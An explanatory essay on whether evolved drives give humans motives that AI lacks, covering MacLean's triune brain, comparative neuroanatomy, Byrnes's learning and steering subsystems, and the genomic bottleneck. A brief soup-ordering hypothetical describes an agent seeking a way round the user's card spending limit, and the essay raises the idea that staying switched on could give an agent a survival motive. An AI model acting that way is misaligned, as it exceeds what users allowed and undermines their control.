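# Whether evolution gave human intelligence and motivation something that AI lacks

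## The argument and its premises

Human intelligence evolved and artificial intelligence (AI) did not, and many neuroscientists and AI researchers think this difference affects how AI will behave. Their argument is roughly that reasoning, language and planning arrived late in the history of the brain, on top of much older structures that make people want things such as food, safety, sex, social standing and the welfare of their children. In this account, ancestral life, usually pictured as that of Stone Age hunter-gatherers, determined those wants. They conclude that an AI system has no such wants, however clever it becomes, because it has no ancestors.

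People use this argument for two largely unrelated purposes. Some want to reassure, arguing that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to resist being switched off, let alone to take over the world. Others want to point out a defect. They argue that a machine that skipped half a billion years of evolution has only the top layer of a mind, and that its intelligence will have gaps because the other layers are missing.

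A woman comes home hungry at seven in the evening and decides to make lentil soup. She has lentils but no onions, and the shop shuts at eight, so she goes there first. Across town, a man asks an AI agent (a program that can carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser) to plan the same soup and get the ingredients. The agent finds a recipe, checks it against his list of what is in the cupboard, and orders onions before the last delivery slot closes. Written down, the two plans could match line for line. Anyone who accepts the argument will say that the woman and the agent differ in where their goals came from.

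### Four premises and two conclusions

The argument is easier to test in pieces. It has four premises:

1. Layer: human intelligence is a recent addition that sits on older brain structures.
2. Source: those older structures supply human motives.
3. Ancestry: the conditions in which our ancestors lived set what those motives are.
4. Absence: AI never went through this history, and has nothing that does the same work.

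People then draw one or both of these conclusions. The motive conclusion is that AI lacks human motives such as survival, dominance and care. The intelligence conclusion is that AI's intelligence is limited, or differs from human intelligence, because AI lacks the evolved base.

Absence is the only premise about machines. Someone who proved Layer, Source and Ancestry would learn a good deal about the woman but nothing about the agent. Absence combines two claims. Nobody disputes the first, that AI systems have no evolutionary past. The second, that nothing inside them plays the role that evolved motives play in people, is much stronger and harder to establish, and it is easy to move from the first to the second without noticing.

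Each conclusion also needs its own further assumption. The conclusion about motives assumes that a motive like survival can come only from evolution. An obvious worry is that an agent ordering onions has to stay switched on to finish the task, which could give it such a motive without evolution. The conclusion about intelligence assumes that good thinking depends on whatever the older structures contribute. Either assumption could be true while the other is false.

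The people who use the argument divide along these lines. Four of them draw the motive conclusion. Jeff Hawkins, who studies the neocortex to build machines on its principles, said in the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2021) that a machine equivalent of the neocortex would have no desire to live unless its builders gave it one. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never faced natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), traces values to the need of living things to keep themselves alive, and finds no such need in AI. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, leans towards the intelligence conclusion. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy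 — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), that today's networks resemble a piece of cortex, and that engineers have not really replicated the brain's more ancient parts, with their emotions and instincts.

Zador holds both conclusions. In the same year as the reassuring essay, Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from wiring specified by the genome rather than from clever learning, and that AI is limited by its lack of such wiring. A colt, for example, walks within hours of birth, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. Four years later, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and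 colleagues, 2023) similarly argued that AI lacks abilities that animals inherit from over 500 million years of evolution. Its 27 authors include Hawkins and LeCun.

Three people who tell the public not to fear an AI with a will to survive also endorse the claim that AI lacks something important from evolution. These views are consistent because "the evolved base" covers two different things. It includes drives, such as the woman's hunger, as well as inborn skill and the readiness to acquire it, which she uses when she chops an onion or smells that the pot is about to burn. Zador and LeCun find AI's lack of drives comforting, but Zador considers its lack of inborn skill a handicap. One could also hold that AI lacks this skill but will seek power anyway.

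### Where the hungry woman's goal came from

When some individuals inherit traits that help them leave more offspring than others, natural selection makes those traits more common with each generation. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised reproductive success in past environments. Hunger is a clear example, since animals that felt no urge to eat left few descendants. Not every useful trait is an adaptation. People can read, but writing is only about five thousand years old and nobody has an adaptation for it; they read with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Because adaptations are defined by their effects in past environments, they can also do harm today.

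Four parts of the brain come up often in this debate. The cortex is the folded outer sheet, about 2.5 millimetres thick and, spread flat, the size of a large dinner napkin. It handles much of perception, language and planning. Nearly all of it in humans is neocortex, the form found in mammals. Hawkins puts the neocortex at about 75 per cent of the brain in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, deep in each hemisphere, and helps to select actions and to learn which ones bring rewards. The hypothalamus, roughly the size of an almond, sits at the base of the brain and monitors the body's energy, water, temperature and hormones. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It keeps breathing and heartbeat going, controls many reflexes, and contains some of the cells that send signals to the striatum when something good has happened.

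At seven o'clock, the woman's stomach has been empty for hours. Gut hormones and other signals of low fuel change the activity of cells in her hypothalamus and brainstem, and she feels hungry. Hunger is an innate drive, a genetically specified disposition that makes some states rewarding or aversive before anyone has learned anything about them. She learned about lentil soup, perhaps from her mother, and it became her goal tonight because she expects it to end her hunger. The onions are an instrumental goal because she wants them only for the soup. So even in the human case, most of the plan's content is learned, and the evolved part is the drive that started the planning.

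Together, Layer and Source imply that this push comes from old brain tissue and the plan from new. The best-known version of this picture is Paul MacLean's "triune brain", which has a reptilian, an old mammalian and a new mammalian part. Source still allows people to resist urges from the hypothalamus. The woman might be fasting for religious reasons and go to bed hungry. Hawkins himself, in a passage from *A Thousand Brains* quoted by Kirkus Reviews, writes of people who devote their lives to mathematics or music in defiance of "the old brain's genetic urging". A defender of Source would need evidence that even the wish to fast draws on some older motive, perhaps belonging or fear.

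The argument about ancestry refers to the Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, which runs from the earliest known stone tools, about 3.3 million years ago, to about 12,000 years ago, around the beginnings of farming. People treat it as the setting in which human nature took shape because it covers more than 99 per cent of the time since those first tools. Cosmides and Tooby's *Evolutionary Psychology* (1993) sets out a research programme that uses evolutionary biology to study the structure of the human mind. Their best-known slogan is that our modern skulls house a Stone Age mind. The biologist E. O. Wilson made a similar point at a public event in 2009, though he was talking about humanity's prospects, not AI. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, he said "We have paleolithic emotions", along with medieval institutions and godlike technology.

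The woman's hunger is much older than the Paleolithic, since fish also get hungry. Zador places our first vertebrate ancestors about 500 million years ago, the basic plan of the neocortex at about 100 million, and modern humans at a few hundred thousand. A Stone Age past might explain why she would rather eat with friends than alone, or why she adds more salt than is good for her, but not why she wants to eat. The appeal to ancestry can therefore be read broadly, as saying that *some* past environment set each motive, or narrowly, as crediting the Paleolithic. Zador and LeCun need only the broad reading. The survival instinct they describe goes back to the nervous systems of the simplest animals, and the conclusion about motives would be unaffected if the Paleolithic had changed no human motive.

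### Where the agent's goal came from

Most agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of human writing and assigns a probability *p* to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the error, usually −log *p* for the right token. It repeats this on an enormous scale; Patel gives 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. A network that predicts text this well has learned a great deal about lentils, shops and closing times, as well as how hungry people talk.

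A network fresh from pretraining does not yet reliably carry out requests. Given the man's message about soup, it might write a second message in the same style, as if continuing a web forum thread. Developers deal with this in a further stage that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The system acts, a rule called the reward function turns the outcome into a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In symbols, if *r* is the reward and π is the system's policy (its tendency to take each action in each situation), training adjusts π to raise the expected value of *r*.

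To train a grocery agent, developers might run a hundred simulated orders and score each one 1 if the right food arrives on time and 0 if it does not. If three attempts succeed, training strengthens every step in those three, including any pointless detours. Karpathy, who explained the method to Patel using a maths problem, considers this a very noisy way to learn. Conversation has no simple check, so the score comes from people's judgements of the answers, often through a second network trained to predict those judgements. Heylighen points out that feedback alone would be far too slow to teach a model what it knows, which is why training on text comes first.

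A reward function is a scoring rule that determines which behaviour gets stronger, which is different from a goal. A system can come out of training without wanting the score or even representing it. The same gap exists in humans. Natural selection "scored" the woman's ancestors by their surviving offspring, but she wants soup this evening.

The agent's immediate source for its goal was the man's request. Heylighen more or less stops there, writing that an AI's goals are subordinate to those of its users. This is partly right, since the man asked for soup because he was hungry, and the agent's goal therefore traces back to his hypothalamus. But the request alone explains too little, because a calculator or an untrained network given the same sentence would not start working towards soup. The agent treats the request as a task to finish because developers strengthened that behaviour, many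 thousands of times over, in a model that had already learned how people pursue things.

The agent's lack of ancestors therefore shows only that it has no evolved motive. Whether it has any motive at all depends on what training produced. Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (2025), accepts that LLMs did not go through the selection that gave animals their drives for power and status. He then lists other pressures and describes their results with words for wanting: an urge to collect task rewards and a craving for the average user's upvote. Heylighen considers much the same training and allows AI only "acquired preferences", in contrast to the "inherent values" of a creature that can die.

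Part of that disagreement is about words, and the soup example gives a way to get past them. Suppose the woman finds that the shop has closed early. She tries the petrol station, then knocks on a neighbour's door, because she is still hungry. Now suppose the man's order fails. If the agent reports the failure and stops, it is hard to see anything in it that resembles her hunger. If it tries a second shop, then a third, then looks for a way round the spending limit on his card, something in it plays at least part of the role that hunger plays in her, even though the agent has no ancestors. The first half of Absence is true of that persistent agent, but the second half is doubtful.

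## Whether the brain was built in layers

Paul MacLean, who devised the triune brain, was an American physician and neuroscientist. According to McGill University's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, he treated traumatised soldiers in the Pacific during the Second World War and came away preoccupied with how one species could be so bright and so foolish. His answer, which he first formulated in 1959 and named in the early 1970s, was that every human skull contains three brains competing for control of behaviour. He thought they had appeared in this order:

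| Brain | Main structures | What MacLean thought it did | When he thought it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptilian | Basal ganglia (deep structures that include the striatum) | Territory, foraging, courtship, displays of aggression, routine | With reptiles |
| Old mammalian | "Limbic system": amygdala, hippocampus, septum, hypothalamus, cingulate cortex | Emotion, maternal care, vocal calls, play | With early mammals |
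| New mammalian | Neocortex | Language, abstract planning, tool-making, self-awareness | With later mammals, above all humans |

Versions of the model differ in which structures they include. *Art therapy and neuroscience* lists the triune brain among the myths of its field, and in its version the third brain also includes the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) describes a version in which the brainstem replaces the basal ganglia at the bottom.

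MacLean meant "three brains" almost literally. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* quotes a passage in which he credited each one with "its own special intelligence, its own subjectivity", along with a separate memory and sense of time. In one of his experiments, a male monkey that threatened its own reflection, apparently taking it for a rival, stopped doing so after MacLean cut out the tissue he regarded as reptilian. The monkey therefore needed that tissue for the display, but the result doesn't show when the tissue evolved or whether it can do anything by itself, and the theory made claims about both.

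The astronomer Carl Sagan heard MacLean speak at a conference in 1971 and described MacLean's idea of three brains in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which won a Pulitzer Prize. Sagan presented the idea as speculation, but many of his readers took it as fact. By the time MacLean published his own book on the subject in 1990, neuroscientists knew that much of the idea was wrong.

Psychology teachers were slower to drop the idea that the brain was built in layers. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, checked 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Salon (2020) reports that 14 of them mentioned brain evolution and that 12 of those (86 per cent) got it wrong. Cesario et al. divide the mistake into two beliefs, that newer brain structures appeared on top of older ones as vertebrates (animals with backbones)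 evolved, and that the newer structures brought complex abilities such as flexible behaviour and language. They write that researchers who study the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject this picture.

The second half matters more to the argument about AI, because the claim that engineers have built the clever part of a brain and left out the part that wants things depends on the brain having a separate clever part.

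### What older brains already contained

Lizards are more like distant cousins of humans than ancestors. The last common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles lived about 320 million years ago, and the lizard line has been evolving for as long as ours has. This conflicts with MacLean's order, which ranks living animals with lizards at the bottom and humans at the top.

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt looked for the reptile core directly by comparing the brain of an Australian bearded dragon with that of a mouse. They measured gene activity in more than 280,000 of the lizard's brain cells and sorted its neurons into 233 types. The institute's *Dragons and Brain Evolution* (2022) reports that most areas of the brain contain a mixture of ancient and new types. Under MacLean's theory, the mouse should have had the lizard's types as an intact old core,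 with new types only in regions that mammals added later. Lizards have also evolved neurons of their own, so their brains don't match MacLean's reptilian brain either.

The structures go back much further than he supposed. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, reconstructs the order of changes that led to the mammalian brain, relying heavily on the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago. Lampreys have basal ganglia with the same circuits as ours, in all the detail studied so far. They also have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals produces the neocortex. One area of the lamprey's pallium contains a map of what the eye sees, and electrical stimulation of another sets off a range of movements. Cisek acknowledges that lampreys might have evolved these areas separately, but he thinks we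 share them by descent because the wiring and chemistry are so similar. He concludes that vertebrates half a billion years ago already had nearly all the basic pieces of a mammalian brain, arranged in much the same way.

That date is earlier than the first reptiles, which rules out a sequence in which reptiles contributed the basal ganglia, early mammals the emotions and later mammals the cortex. Even the neocortex grew out of a patch of pallium that was already there. Cisek suggests that it could grow so much in mammals partly because of how fibres from the thalamus enter the pallium. In mammals they enter at right angles to the surface and form columns, and a brain can add more columns of the same kind without much extra wiring. In birds and reptiles the fibres enter along the surface, which makes it harder to add more units in this way.

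The neocortex is also neither recent nor distinctively human, since all mammals have one. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2026) compared the visual cortex of opossums and mice, whose ancestors diverged early in mammalian history. The layered arrangement was broadly the same in both, though some cell types had changed in each lineage. The later change in primates, and especially in humans, was mostly an increase in the size of the neocortex.

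Cisek also makes a more speculative proposal about function. He starts with a hypothetical sea creature that lived over 750 million years ago. When hungry, it stayed and filtered the water around it if there was food there, and swam off if there was none. Either way, the behaviour tended to remove the condition that had triggered it, much as a thermostat switches off the heating that it switched on. In his account, the rest of brain evolution extended this kind of control further into the world. Smell allowed animals to judge food before eating it, the pallium gave them more ways of getting it, and the basal ganglia helped to choose among those ways. On this view, the woman who finds the shop shut and tries the petrol station is using the same kind of control, with many more steps.

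Cisek's account stops well short of human reasoning, and he says that parts of it may need correcting. But he thinks it unlikely that a separate reasoning system appeared on top of the older systems within the last few million years. If he is right, there is no detachable reasoning layer for engineers to copy, which counts against picturing AI as a neocortex on its own. Human planning would also have grown out of the control of hunger and danger, so thinking and wanting would be more closely tied than MacLean allowed. That might support the view that AI's intelligence is incomplete.

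### Where the emotional brain ends

Researchers disagree about which regions belong in MacLean's middle layer. In 1878 the French anatomist Paul Broca called the rim of cortex around the inner edge of each hemisphere the "great limbic lobe", from the Latin for border. *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate networks for memory and emotion* credits the American physician James Papez with a 1937 theory of emotion based on a loop linking two parts of this rim, the hippocampus and cingulate cortex, with the hypothalamus and thalamus. MacLean coined the term "limbic system" in 1952. Later writers added more regions, including the prefrontal cortex, insula, thalamus and basal ganglia, according to *From lobotomy to connectomics*. With these additions, the limbic system included parts of both MacLean's reptilian brain and his new mammalian brain.

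Recent papers still draw the border of the limbic system in different places. *The anterior and medial thalamic nuclei and the human limbic system* includes the cingulate bundle, the fibres that run beneath the cingulate cortex. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* groups the cingulate cortex with the neocortex, and says that the limbic system still has no settled functional definition or even a settled list of parts. An older review, *The limbic system* (Rajmohan and Mohandas, 2007), calls it a functional concept that is useful but "not empirically proven".

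A fuzzy border alone does not refute MacLean's theory, since many useful categories have one. But the theory also needs the limbic system to be a unit with its own job, and it does not appear to have one. The hippocampus is at least as important for memory and navigation as for emotion. Steffen and colleagues argue that the brain has no purely emotional or purely cognitive circuits, and that emotion and reasoning depend on each other. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* cites findings that emotion contributes to social decisions and to inferring what other people are thinking. It also argues that these supposedly primitive regions kept evolving in the human lineage. Their functions may therefore have changed since they first evolved.

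### Clever animals without a neocortex

Birds are the hardest case for the view that intelligence arrived with the neocortex, because they do not have one. They have clumps of neurons where mammals have six layers. Ravens nevertheless plan ahead, and crows count and use tools, although anatomists a century ago concluded that birds acted mostly by reflex. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structure at Ruhr University Bochum, says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. That may overstate what birds can do, but the argument here requires only that they do a good deal of flexible thinking.

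In the 1960s Harvey Karten, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the wiring of a part of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge and found circuits much like those of the mammalian neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, showed that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately. For years one camp studied adult wiring while the other studied embryos.

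In February 2025 *Science* published three studies that tried to combine the two. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025), examined a circuit that mammals, birds and reptiles all have. The circuit has three types of excitatory neuron, which pass signals on. The first receives sensory information through the thalamus, the second combines it, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. To see how the circuit forms in chicks, the researchers injected embryos at three stages with a chemical that cells take up as they copy their DNA. This labelled the neurons that were forming at the time, and the researchers later looked at where those neurons had settled.

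The neurons form in different orders in chicks and mice. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the receiving neurons form first. In the mouse neocortex, other neurons form before the receiving neurons, and the combining neurons form last. In geckos, one circuit formed in the bird's order and another in an order closer to the mammal's, but the team had only two or three gecko embryos for each stage and so ran no statistics on them. The researchers then pooled about 3,100 early-forming neurons from each of chick and mouse and grouped them by gene activity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which damp signals down, did. The team concluded that birds and mammals had kept their common ancestor's inhibitory neurons but had separately evolved similar circuits for processing what they sense.

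The other two papers complicate the story. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) mapped the cell types of the chicken's pallium and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. They too found that most inhibitory neurons are shared. But according to Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025), some excitatory neurons in the deeper layers of the neocortex probably have the same origin as neurons in a bird region called the mesopallium. A Belgian team used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off in chicken, mouse and human brain cells. VIB's *A new view on 300 million years of brain evolution* (2025) reports that the team also found certain bird neurons that resemble those of the deep neocortex.

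Zaremba's team also found that, in the chicken, neurons that start out in different parts of the embryo can end up as nearly the same type. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had assumed that neurons count as inherited from a common ancestor only if they arise in the same embryonic region. If a neuron's birthplace is a less reliable guide to its identity than people thought, the evidence from time and place of birth is weaker than it looks. The evidence from gene activity does not depend on that assumption, so it is probably stronger.

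Experts still disagree about who was right. Maria Tosches of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was, Güntürkün thought the results favoured Karten, and Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on two of the studies, said both men were right. A year later, *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* still described the conflict between models of forebrain evolution as unresolved. The bird in these experiments was also the chicken, which is not considered as intelligent as the crow.

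Either answer counts against MacLean. If Karten was right, the circuits that MacLean credited to advanced mammals are at least 320 million years old. If Puelles was right, birds evolved complex thought separately, and a neocortex is one of several ways to produce it. Separate evolution would give Layer some support, because it would mean that mammals evolved new circuitry for processing what they sense and did not just enlarge what they had inherited. But that circuitry would have come from changes in how existing tissue developed, not from a new brain placed on top of it.

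### What MacLean's defenders can keep

MacLean still has admirers, including some psychiatrists. *Neural and Mental Hierarchies* describes how evolutionary psychiatrists use his model to interpret symptoms as old survival strategies that no longer fit. Depression, for example, may resemble the submissive behaviour of an animal that has lost a contest for rank, which helps keep the peace in a group-living species. For these psychiatrists, MacLean's important point was that ancient responses persist in people and can conflict with what they are trying to do. That could well be true, but it does not require a brain built in layers, since a response can survive even when every region of the brain has changed. McGill's article criticises the theory but accepts that a therapist might find the lizard brain a useful metaphor for a patient's impulses.

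A better defence of the layered view is that some parts of the brain are older than others, and the hypothalamus, which registers the woman's hunger, is among the oldest. In Cisek's own reconstruction, the worm-like ancestor of vertebrates had little more than a rudimentary hypothalamus attached to a hindbrain and a spinal cord, and the forebrain structures that became the basal ganglia and cortex expanded later. *Five Breakthroughs*, which Cisek's work partly inspired, sets out a sequence of changes from early animals to humans. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* gives MacLean's grouping some anatomical support by tracing the core limbic structures to a common embryonic source, distinct from that of the neocortex. MacLean's critics can accept all of this, but they object to the idea that the old parts stayed as they were while evolution added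 finished new ones on top.

The part of the layered picture that holds up best is that some of what a brain does, like the woman's hunger, depends on wiring that genes specify quite tightly, while some, like her knowledge of lentils, depends mostly on learning. This difference exists however old the tissue is, and it does not match MacLean's divisions. He put the striatum in the reptilian brain, for instance, although it does a good deal of learning. Researchers who want to keep something of his picture now mostly divide the brain by how much each circuit learns, and Hawkins's distinction between an "old brain" and a "new brain" is easiest to defend if it means something like that.

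The Layer premise therefore needs revising. The thinking part of the brain is recent only in its size, and it does not rest on an older part that evolution left unchanged. Nor does a structure's position in the brain establish what it does, so nobody can show that a motive is ancient, or that a machine lacks it, by pointing to the bottom of a diagram. Hunger and fear are still far older than language, but an argument that AI has the intelligence without the motives has to rest on what particular circuits do and how they come to do it.

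## The division between learning circuits and steering circuits

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised 2026), a series of posts, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, sorts brain regions by whether they are useful before they have learned anything. He thinks some regions start an animal's life producing output that helps it no more than random signals would, and become useful only through learning. He calls these the learning subsystem and estimates that they make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. They include the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, whose circuits are active and useful from birth because genes specify what they do.

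In Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, genes still specify how each region learns, how fast it learns and which other regions it connects to. This differs from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate, though people easily confuse the two. Byrnes compares it to an untrained neural network, which produces useless output because its weights are random, even though engineers have already chosen its structure and learning procedure. What is learned also doesn't have to come from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a young bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but doesn't encode how to sing one. The bird learns to sing it by trial and error, so the song is both innate and learned.

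The steering subsystem can also change, but more narrowly. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because of a circuit in the hypothalamus that in effect counts their wins. Byrnes sees this as a single adjustable setting, whereas a learning circuit may have thousands or millions.

In this account, steering circuits run some reactions by themselves, such as vomiting or getting goosebumps in the cold, and also send the learning subsystem the signals that train it. In reinforcement learning terms, they supply the reward function. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* gives the example of squirrels and people, whose cortexes probably learn in roughly similar ways. A squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, so its cortex learns a lot about nuts, while a person's brainstem rewards gaining status, so their cortex learns a lot about people. Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.

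When the woman who wanted lentil soup is hungry, her hypothalamus starts rewarding her cortex for getting food. But her cortex had to learn what lentil soup is, and no gene could specify in advance which of her neurons would come to represent it. An essay in Asterisk explains Byrnes's solution to this problem. He proposes a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in and around the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem. After enough bowls of soup, the neurons that represent soup reliably predict the response to food, so just thinking of soup becomes attractive. The essay praises the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

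The boundary between the two subsystems runs through MacLean's limbic system, with the hypothalamus on one side and the hippocampus and amygdala on the other. Unlike MacLean, Byrnes doesn't think either subsystem evolved first. He argues that the earliest vertebrates already had a simple version of each, and that insects probably have both too. In fruit flies, smell signals go separately to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn.

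Both parts have grown since then, but unequally. The telencephalon, the front part of the brain that contains the cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 51 per cent of a chicken's, 77 per cent of some parrots' and 87 per cent of a human's. Byrnes infers that flexible behaviour needs a very large learning subsystem. That would also explain how birds can be clever without a neocortex.

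### Why a mouse sees a hawk twice

Byrnes argues that each subsystem needs its own way of processing what the animal senses, and his main example is a mouse under a hawk. The original experiment, in Yilmaz and Meister's *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (2013), showed that a dark disc expanding on a screen overhead makes a mouse run for shelter or freeze, while an expanding white disc does not. *Catch me if you can* points out that even laboratory mice that have never met a bird of prey run from the dark disc. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled in 75 per cent of trials when the disc was overhead but only 53 per cent when it was at the side, where they were also slower to start.

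*Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes* summarises the circuit behind this reaction. Cells in the retina send signals to the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. The activity of neurons there reflects how threatening the disc is, and they excite neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal grey, another part of the midbrain. Once that excitation crosses a threshold, the mouse runs. It can react within a quarter of a second, which suggests that little processing happens along the way, according to *The neural circuits of innate fear*.

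The visual cortex also receives the image of the disc, but Byrnes argues that the mouse needs a second detector because genes can connect a detector to the escape circuit only if they also specify that detector. The cortex learns patterns from whatever the animal sees. One of them may be an expanding dark shape, but nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent it, so genes cannot connect those neurons to the escape circuit. Inherited detectors, however, cover only what mattered to many generations of mice, so no mouse could inherit one for the smell of a particular tree. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited the brain's double sensory systems as an example of clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would build both systems into an AI.

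Several experiments support the separation. *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses* (Zhao, Liu and Cang, 2014) reports that the visual cortex affects how strongly the colliculus responds to the disc but not which shapes it responds to. *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* identifies neurons that mice need for learning a fear but not for reacting to a visual threat. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, showing mice the disc repeatedly without harm weakened their reaction, and an electric shock brought it back. A group of cells in the hippocampus was necessary for the learned fear but not the innate one.

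*The neural basis of defensive behaviour evolution in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) compares two species of deer mouse. One lives among dense plants and usually runs from the disc, while the other lives in open fields and briefly freezes. When Baier and colleagues switched on neurons in the periaqueductal grey, only the first species sped up. When they damped those neurons, the first species started running as late as the second does. Evolution seems to have changed this behaviour by changing one circuit in the midbrain, as we would expect if genes specify that circuit closely.

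Other findings are harder for Byrnes to explain. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, traced running and freezing to two separate groups of neurons in the colliculus. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes routes for freezing that run from the colliculus to the amygdala, which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem. If the amygdala is useless until it has learned, it is unclear how it could help a mouse freeze at the first disc it sees, unless earlier frights had trained it. Byrnes allows for minor exceptions, but this possible exception is central to his own example.

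Experience also shapes the reflex. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022) kept three-week-old mice in the dark for a week and then showed them the disc for the first time. On average, these mice ran for shelter in 22 per cent of trials and froze in 30 per cent. Mice that had spent the week in a similar box with normal lighting ran in 54 per cent and froze in 7.5 per cent. Narushima and colleagues also tested 12 normally raised mice a few days after their eyes opened, and 11 did not run. An innate reaction can therefore take weeks to appear, and may need ordinary experience to develop normally.

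Mice can eventually learn to ignore the disc, and *Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) examines where that learning happens. The mice needed certain visual areas of the cortex while they were learning but not afterwards. By then the lasting change was in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a structure beneath the cortex that inhibits escape. Here the cortex trained a lower circuit, the reverse of the usual direction in Byrnes's account. He can accommodate this because he accepts that circuits outside the learning subsystem have some adjustable settings, but his theory becomes harder to test as he counts more kinds of change as settings.

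### What a genome can specify

Part of the reason for thinking that genes leave a great deal to learning is arithmetic. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the units of DNA code. Each takes one of four forms, so it holds 2 bits of information:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

The human genome can hold about 6 × 10^9 bits, slightly more than a compact disc. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording which of some 10^11 neurons a synapse leads to takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. A full list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

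In a 2019 paper, Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It does not constrain very small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections would take under 60,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds around 200 million bits.

The calculation shows that the human genome can't list every connection, but it could still encode a lot of innate wiring as rules. A short rule such as "connect each cell of type A to the nearest cells of type B" could specify millions of synapses. Zador thinks evolution has found many such rules, and that they explain much of what animals can do without learning.

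*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), which Zador co-wrote, tested the idea on artificial networks. A small network stood in for the genome and, given labels for any two neurons in a much larger network, produced the strength of the connection between them. Some of the large networks built this way performed almost as well as fully trained networks before any further training, although the small networks took up orders of magnitude less space than the connections they encoded. On harder problems, the compressed wiring also helped networks learn new tasks. So a cortex could in principle have useful skills at birth despite the bottleneck, and the bottleneck alone doesn't show that it lacks them.

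Connections that genes leave unspecified might be random. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, and Byrnes doubts that genes determine the exact inputs of each one. In fruit flies, the corresponding cells connect differently even in genetically identical animals. If granule cells mix their inputs at random, the cells that receive the mixture can't use it until they learn which signals matter. Many areas of the cortex have similar cells, which is one reason Byrnes thinks the cortex also learns from scratch.

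### Where the brain has most kinds of cell

Rules of this sort apply to types of cell, so ten types of neuron allow 100 possible rules about which type connects to which, and a thousand types allow a million. We might therefore expect closely specified circuits to contain more cell types than learning circuits. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reports this pattern in mice.

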